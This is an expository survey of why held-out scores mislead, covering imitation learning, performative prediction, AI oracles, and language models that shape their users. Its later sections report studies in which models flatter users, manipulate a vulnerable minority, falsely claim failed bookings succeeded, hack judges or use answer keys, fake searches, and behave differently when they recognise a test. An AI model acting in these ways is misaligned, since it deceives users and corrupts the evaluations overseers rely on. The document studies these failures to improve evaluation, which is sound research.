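Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues report results by Wang and co-authors from a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But it needed 2.9 interventions on average compared with 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen of the game *Pong*. This reduced the policy's held-out loss but also lowered its score.

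The previous action often causes this fault because experts mostly continue what they were doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. If a driver changes action once every 50 frames, a policy that repeats the last action is right on 98% of held-out frames but wrong on every frame where the driver changes action.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then choose the subset by letting the policy act and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Both methods require information from outside the demonstrations. *GABRIL* (2025) adds records of where people look to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

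### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of causal confusion called the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames and starts moving in only one, so in the training data a car with a speed of zero almost always stays at zero. The policy learns to treat zero speed as a reason to stay stopped, and after stopping it may never drive off.

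The researchers trained policies on up to 100 hours of simulated driving by a program with full knowledge of the road. They attributed a failed trip to inertia if the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of failures attributed to inertia rose with the amount of training data. More hours of similar driving strengthened the false pattern that a stopped car stays stopped, and the policies trained on only ten hours did best in most conditions.

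As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would use traffic lights and free road as cues. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reduced the problem further by training explicitly on when to stop and go, though a few failures remained. According to the paper, a stalled car on a busy road often gets going again because the vehicles around it move and change its view. On an empty road, the view doesn't change, so the car stays stopped.

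Robot arms have a similar difficulty with pauses. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies to attach a leg to a simulated table. Human demonstrators hesitate before a grasp, but a policy that receives only the last two frames has no record of how long it has paused. Some policies lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. Three rounds of a variant of DAgger, in which the expert takes over shortly before a failure, corrected missed insertions but did not eliminate the idling and repetition, because the expert's corrections also contained pauses. Zeng and colleagues conclude that accumulating error was a major factor with 100 demonstrations, but that with 200 or more, the expert's dependence on information unavailable to the policy mattered more. They ran this comparison on only one task.

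### Held-out error and success on a real robot arm

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Cowling (2026) compared held-out scores with the results of 930 trials on an inexpensive real arm in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and trained policies on 12 to 200 of the rest.

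The study covered four types of policy. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, while Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into one. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from pretrained models. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on the data both with and without the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement, and tested 82 trained policies on the arm in all. A policy's held-out error was the average difference between its actions and the demonstrator's, over the number of steps the robot would carry out before its next observation.

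Among the policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. The rank correlation between error and success across the five combinations of policy and data was +0.90; it would be −1 if lower error always went with more success. With five items, +0.90 means that ranking them by error and by success gives the same order except for one swapped neighbouring pair. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest held-out error in the study and succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials.

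This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Five items in random order would produce a correlation of at least +0.90 about 4% of the time. The errors also cover different lengths of time, and predictions further ahead are harder. Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy over 24, which by itself favours Diffusion Policy.

| Policy | Steps scored | Trials in which the arm never moved | Correlation of held-out error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone |
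|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 0% | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 0% | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 47% | −0.68 | −0.62 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 24 | 9% | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | 24 | 96% | −0.23 | −0.34 |

Within each type of policy, lower held-out error went with higher success. But the last two columns are nearly equal, because more demonstrations both lowered the error and raised success. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, held-out error did not predict which would do better. For example, four SmolVLA policies trained on 200 demonstrations from different random starting points had held-out errors within about 1% of each other, but their arms started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials.

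The most common failure in the study was an arm that never left its rest position. No demonstration contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The closest frames are at the start of a recording, when the demonstrator was still holding the arm in place. Holding still is correct in those frames, so the behaviour that makes a policy fail also raises its held-out score. As with the stopped cars, an arm that holds still keeps producing the same image, so the policy gets no new input that would make it move the arm.

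In four matched comparisons, removing the idle start from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, which supports this explanation. The held-out scores, though, got slightly worse. The two sets of held-out scores come from different frames and are not strictly comparable, but neither indicated such a large improvement.

For SmolVLA, held-out error had a correlation of −0.81 with success in trials where the arm moved, but only −0.18 with how often the arm moved at all. The study's only fair comparison between types of policy is between SmolVLA and π0.5, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a held-out error of 4.98 and π0.5 had 5.11. SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the trials in which the arm moved but only 38% of all trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 73% of both. The similar held-out errors correctly indicated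 that the two policies were about equally good once the arm moved, which was the part of the task the errors covered.

Using the training loss instead of the error in the actions can also mislead developers about when to stop training. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to recover demonstrations from noisy copies, and their held-out loss measures how well they do this across all noise levels. That loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in their final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through.

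Part of the failure to start came from the lighting, because Cowling ran the trials in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In a separate test with brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 for the same policies in dim light. SmolVLA's starts rose only from 32 to 36 of 50. The study is limited to one task, one model of arm and one laboratory, and most policies had only ten trials each, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate. The size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere. The reason held-out demonstrations missed the most common failure does not depend on those details, since any recording of a successful demonstration ends with the task done.

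## Whether a predictor is rewarded for changing the world

The arms and cars that stayed still kept producing the images that led them to stay still, but nothing in their training had rewarded this, because they learned from recordings that their own behaviour could not affect. It is easy to confuse three claims about such a system: that its output changes the world, that its training rewards such changes, and that the system aims at them.

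Suppose a company trains a navigation app on last year's traffic. The app's forecasts then redirect thousands of drivers, which changes the traffic. Training doesn't reward this, because last year's traffic is the same whatever the app predicts. Now suppose the company runs several versions in different cities and keeps the one with the smallest error in live use. The winner may be a version that happens to send everyone onto one ring road, where the jam is easy to predict. The company has then rewarded a change in traffic, but the winning version may not represent how drivers react. It aims to cause the jam only if its forecasts depend on their effect on drivers, for example if it would stop favouring the ring road once drivers ignored its advice.

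*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws similar distinctions. An incentive to change the data is present if changing it would improve measured performance. The incentive is revealed if training would tend to teach the behaviour to a sufficiently capable learner, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

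### Forecasts that come true once announced

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version of their argument.

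Let p be the announced probability of an event, and f(p) its actual probability after the announcement. The announcement is self-consistent if p = f(p). Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that the difference is zero for some p from 0 to 1. A forecaster who announces that p will have stated the event's actual probability.

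The argument fails if f is discontinuous. For example, the school that helps its pupils only when it predicts a graduation rate below 50% has no self-consistent forecast. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics believe the result hardly ever applies because real social reactions are rarely continuous. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

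Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles jumps in the response by letting the forecaster randomise. The school could toss a coin each year and announce either 49.9% or 50.1%. Half the year groups would get help and graduate, so forecasts and outcomes would agree on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such a rule from observed outcomes alone, however outcomes respond to forecasts, as long as forecasts affect outcomes and not features. The remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. But the forecasts pass only the tests the forecaster chose. Anyone who knew the school's cutoff could predict each outcome exactly from the announcement.

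There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. With slightly different numbers from theirs, suppose that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.95)

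| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0.036 |

Announcing a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of a bank run would make that probability correct. A self-consistent forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 95% but 0.25 at 50%. A predictor scored on accuracy therefore does better by announcing either extreme than by announcing 50%, and it scores equally well whether the result is a calm week or a probable bank run.

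If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the latest actual chance, any starting forecast below 50% leads to 5%, and any above 50% leads to 95%. The first forecast therefore determines which chance the bank ends up with, even though the newspaper never tried to influence the outcome.

### Why the best-scoring forecast may not come true

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting their true belief always gives the forecaster the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error is strictly proper if lower errors earn higher scores. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly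 in 1956.

Without that assumption, a wrong forecast can get the best score. Announcing a 0% chance of a run has a lower expected error than announcing 5%, even though the actual chance is then 3.6%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing error by learning, which means fitting the current data better, and by steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. On data collected while the newspaper was announcing 5%, a forecast of 0% has an error of 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%. A forecaster that only learned from those data would therefore stay at 5%. But once the newspaper announces 0%, depositors grow calmer and the error falls to 0.036. Training rewards the newspaper's influence if it compares forecasts by their errors after each announcement, but not if it compares them on the same past data.

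For a small exaggeration, the gain from making the outcome more predictable is larger than the penalty for being wrong about the probability, because the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration and the penalty grows with the square of the error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are responses for which the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. If the response is a smooth function drawn at random, then under mild conditions a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

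They also bound the gap. For squared error and two outcomes, setting the slope of the expected error to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 1/2)

where f′(p) is how much the actual probability changes per unit change in the forecast. Suppose that raising the forecast by ten percentage points always raises the actual chance by two. The best-scoring forecast can then be up to 10 points away from the truth, and up to 12.5 points from the self-consistent forecast. The same formula explains why the optimal model in the coin example exaggerated.

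With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people respond to the prediction, a different scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. But such a rule must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated responses, the average gap was equivalent to assigning about seven percentage points of probability to the wrong outcome. Real audiences may respond more or less strongly than the simulated ones.

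Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but within a specific model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more general remedy: not choosing the forecast and its effect together. Retraining does this, and if it settles, it settles on a self-consistent forecast. A prediction market comes close to such a forecast if every trader is small, because no trader can profit much by moving it. Neither method favours a forecast for its effect, but they don't favour the better outcome either, so the newspaper that keeps revising its forecast can still end up at 95%.

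### Training procedures that reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues built simple environments to find out which training procedures reveal an incentive to shift the data. In one, a model guesses two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the model's guess for one exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Ordinary training moves each guess towards the numbers the model has just seen, and it almost never led the model to use this strategy.

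The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the training step size. The error measure stayed the same, but with large populations the models often guessed above 0.5. Those guesses made a copy's next task easier, which lowered its error, so the procedure selected copies that made them.

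In another environment, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so the agents should have defected. Those trained without population-based training did, but those trained with it often cooperated.

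The agents sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every round, before cooperating could benefit them. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier choice when the procedure compares agents. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, had the same fault without any population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, because it mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Setting a system to maximize only the immediate reward may therefore not be enough to hide the incentive.

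Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected which kinds of reader came back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted further. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training produced a larger shift above 60% accuracy and a smaller one below it. The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows a difference between training procedures, not how much real news sites change their readers. Still, a company selects in a similar way when it keeps whichever version of its recommender does best in live tests, and whether training rewards a system for changing its users is also a question for chatbots trained on user approval.

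Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes the next step easier helps whichever learner arrives next instead of itself. In the two simple environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well for the news recommender. A real platform would also have to divide its users into groups that don't influence one another.

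### The debate about oracles

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, discuss this problem mainly in connection with oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical, very capable system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world because people act on its answers, though it seems safer than a system that acts directly. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a series of online essays, includes a story about an oracle called the Predict-O-Matic. An intern in the story argues that several forecasts might each come true if the machine gave it, so the machine must choose between them. A mathematician answers that training only adjusts the machine towards what actually happened, which could cycle without reaching a self-consistent forecast. Demski was unsure who was right and meant the ending to suggest that none of the characters were.

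John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a prediction machine would not produce self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He reasoned that its answer isn't available to it while it is still computing that answer, and that nothing leads it to treat itself differently from any other object in its model of the world. A commenter replied that training could produce the behaviour anyway. If a model's forecasts affect the data used to score it, a version that happens to find self-consistent forecasts will make smaller errors, and training will favour it. The commenter agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the developers trained the model only on data it could not affect and then stopped training, so much of the disagreement is about where the training data come from.

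Demski replied with a case in which self-fulfilling forecasts arise without a search for them. A person often asks the machine what they will do, and usually does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, so later forecasts fit it better, and the forecasts and behaviour settle into an unplanned pattern.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines language models that learn to predict existing text. A model's own predictions never influenced that text, so training doesn't reward the model for taking its influence into account. Training doesn't penalise this either, because the text contains no case where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. How the model answers questions about the future therefore depends on how it generalises. It could imitate the many people in the text who reason about the effects of their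 own predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, though not certain, that a model would choose a forecast because it makes itself come true. It might predict that share prices will fall, prompting investors to sell and push prices down. Training a model to optimise only the accuracy of its current prediction would remove any reason to make later questions easier, but the model could still make that prediction more accurate by forecasting a crash. They worry that such a model would favour highly predictable worlds, which are not generally good ones. People won't reliably refuse to act on forecasts that look bad. An investor who reads that a share will fall is better off selling it, even if every investor would prefer the price to rise.

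One of their proposals is to give the model text that implies a world without powerful AI systems and have it predict what follows. They think it is less promising to ask only about a world where people ignore the model's output. People would be unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer something strange, such as that a deceptive AI had taken control. Other AI systems might also anticipate the model's output and act on it.

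Another proposal is to ask the model only about the past, which a prediction cannot affect. But the model has information that it exists, so it might describe every hypothetical past as leading to its own creation. The researchers ideally want a model whose predictions never depend on the effects those predictions would have, but they don't know how to train one reliably or even define all the effects it should ignore.

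### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A more concrete design comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their counterfactual oracle receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. After each answer, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure". An automated system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

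R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers count, and an answer that nobody reads cannot change F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

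The drawback is that the answers people do read may be wrong. If the chance of a bank run is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle will report 20%, even though depositors in the earlier example would reduce the chance to 15% after reading that. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden answers.

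A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions of this kind. The paper describes a variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users would not lose any real answers.

In the original design, the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 training examples require 100,000 questions. The automated system must also be able to check the outcome without anyone tampering with it. An oracle's prediction of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the prediction is erased. Users also can't pass an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's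 answer. This is a small version of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues see in a world with many AI predictors.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits the harm an answer can do. The oracle could still make an unlikely answer come true by choosing it, so the method suits questions whose best answer doesn't depend on what the oracle says.

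### Competition between forecasters

Users sometimes rely on a forecast to choose between actions. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 5%. A doctor asks a forecaster about both and uses the one with the higher predicted cure rate. The forecaster is scored by its squared error for the treatment the doctor uses. An honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.24, because the doctor chooses A. A forecaster that says A never works has an expected error of only 0.0475, because the doctor chooses B, whose result is easy to predict, and the false claim about A is never tested.

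Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes putting several forecasters in zero-sum competition. With two, each could receive its own score minus the other's. If one lies about A and the doctor chooses B, both have predicted B equally well, so the liar gains nothing. If the doctor chooses A, the liar loses to an honest rival. Hudson proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, which lets the user identify and take the action they most prefer. In a toy environment, training forecasters this way made them more accurate and led to better decisions for the user. It could also eliminate manipulation that the forecasters had already learned.

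## Language models that influence their users and surroundings

A chatbot's reply affects what its user types next, so the model's output shapes its later input. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job. The user may next request help with a resignation letter if the model calls the plan brave, or mention rent if it asks about savings. Developers often test language models on fixed prompts and grade one reply to each, which leaves out how the conversation would have continued.

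A language model can also change things outside the conversation. Many now work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent edits files, updates websites and sends requests, then reads the results in later steps. If it writes a mistaken assumption into a project's documentation, it may treat that assumption as fact the next day. The slowest feedback loop occurs when a developer uses users' reactions to one version of a model to train the next. This training rewards whatever produced those reactions, including influence over the users.

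### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,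 and that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have measured that signal's effect directly.

Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of live users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like the update. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the experts' doubts against the good results and released the update.

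The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test missed the problem mainly because of what it measured. It recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. Flattering replies can do well on all of these measures, so a larger trial might only have measured their popularity more precisely. Distribution shift is a poor explanation, because the participants were real ChatGPT users having their own conversations. A brief trial also can't record how months of agreement affect someone's decisions. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback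 and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some early versions. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns, but they could miss a different fault that users like.

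Live tests work better when the developer's automatic measure is wrong about what users like. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a case in a social chatbot whose developers used reward models, which learn from past reactions to predict which reply people will prefer. Version 12 won more than 70% of comparisons scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The A/B test exposed this because engagement was the developers' actual target, but it would not have exposed a chatbot that kept people engaged by flattering them.

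### Feedback loops at run time

A feedback loop can make a model's output worse even if nobody retrains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model grade a college application essay and suggest improvements, and another copy rewrite it. They repeated this five times. The grading copy gave marks from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and an overall mark.

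The researchers started with 23 essays by real people and varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which produced 92 series of essays per model. They hired 23 people who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject to grade the essays by the same criteria. Three people graded each essay without seeing its history.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the humans' and stayed high in the last round, when the humans' marks fell. Checking the judge against people on the original essays would not have predicted this gap. An extra copy of the judge that saw each essay without its history gave marks close to the human graders', so the gap came from the exchange and not simply from using a language model as a judge.

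The gap between the judge's marks and the humans' marks grew when both copies saw the same three earlier rounds instead of one. When the copies saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the humans' marks kept rising in the later rounds.

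Developers still find this problem in newer, more elaborate loops. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt to get better scores from an automated judge. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the software made the agent begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The scores rose, although the preamble added nothing. Some other runs used the answer key and scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, while runs that didn't use it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

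In that study, the judge's developers adjusted it until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The study attributes the gap to overfitting. Even without tuning, 15 cases would give an imprecise estimate, since Hoeffding's margin for a sample that size is 35 percentage points.

An agent that stores notes on its past work and reads them before later tasks creates a longer feedback loop. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some began to pursue a measure of success at the expense of the task. Testing an agent with an empty memory would miss both changes. *EchoTrace* (2026) examined recommender systems built on language models. Their performance generally declined over time when all new records came from following their own recommendations. The systems' biases were weaker, though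 still present, when half of the new records were users' own choices.

### Approval from simulated audiences and users

In the essay experiment, the judge's marks stopped reflecting the quality they were supposed to measure. A measure can also improve as intended while something it doesn't cover gets worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences and measured harmful content as well as success.

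| Setting | Rise in the target | Accompanying rise in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales: 6.3% | Deceptive marketing: 14.0% |
| Election campaigns | Vote share: 4.9% | Disinformation: 22.3%; populist rhetoric: 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement: 7.5% | Disinformation: 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour: 16.3% |

The harm appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. A seller who tracked only sales would have seen an improvement. The largest figure is a relative increase, and without the starting level it could mean a rise from 1 false post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to 58.

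A model may harm only the few users who reward it for doing so, and averages like these can hide that harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that safety training had made almost harmless in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

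When all the simulated users had exploitable preferences, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted this, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

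The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose exploitable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 70% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval in 69.4% of conversations, and encouraging everyone earns it in 11.6%. Encouraging only the exploitable users earns the highest possible rate, 70.4%, which is one percentage point more than giving everyone sound advice.

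After the 2% experiment, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues explain that a general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour. If 2% of users are exploitable and the model harms 90% of them and nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain about 18 harmful ones, while a test set of any size without exploitable users would contain none.

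Two attempted remedies made the harm harder to detect. The first was to add ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to use another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

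These experiments show what training does if exploitable users exist and reveal themselves in what they write. They don't show how common such users are, because the researchers chose the proportion. The researchers also wrote the descriptions that distinguished the two groups, although the targeting persisted when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. They acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The booking result depends less on an unusual minority, since any user who cannot see that the tool failed might thank the model for a false confirmation.

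Evidence from real people is limited. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat log in which a user praises a model for replies that break its safety rules. Such feedback therefore occurs, but its frequency can't be estimated from one log. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead real human evaluators, though with lower stakes. The GPT-4o episode adds some support, since OpenAI suspects that users' ratings contributed to it, but the company did not report whether the model singled out vulnerable people.

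### Forecasting behaviour before release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later tested models in more realistic conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took conversations that people had held with an older model, removed its last reply and had an unreleased model write a replacement. They used an automated grader to count how often these replies involved misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the rates.

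The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. In 92% of cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 54% of cases, little better than chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the older test did not measure the other misbehaviours.

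Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the deployment data. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, but it was no more accurate on average. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

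Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate these from changes in what users wrote, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replace replies in its own real conversations. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the product, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The remaining error includes both changes the new model caused in users' messages and changes from outside. This error was modest for these releases, but a model with very different abilities could change people's behaviour more.

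The method also tests only one new reply per conversation, so it may miss effects that build up as a user and the new model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Rare harms are also hard to detect, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Testing an agent takes more than replaying old conversations, because an agent's actions change files and other systems. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the OpenAI researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A model that had to pick the real record from a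 pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

### Tests that models recognise

A model is also less likely to recognise a test made from real conversations than one written by hand. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score will be misleading even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

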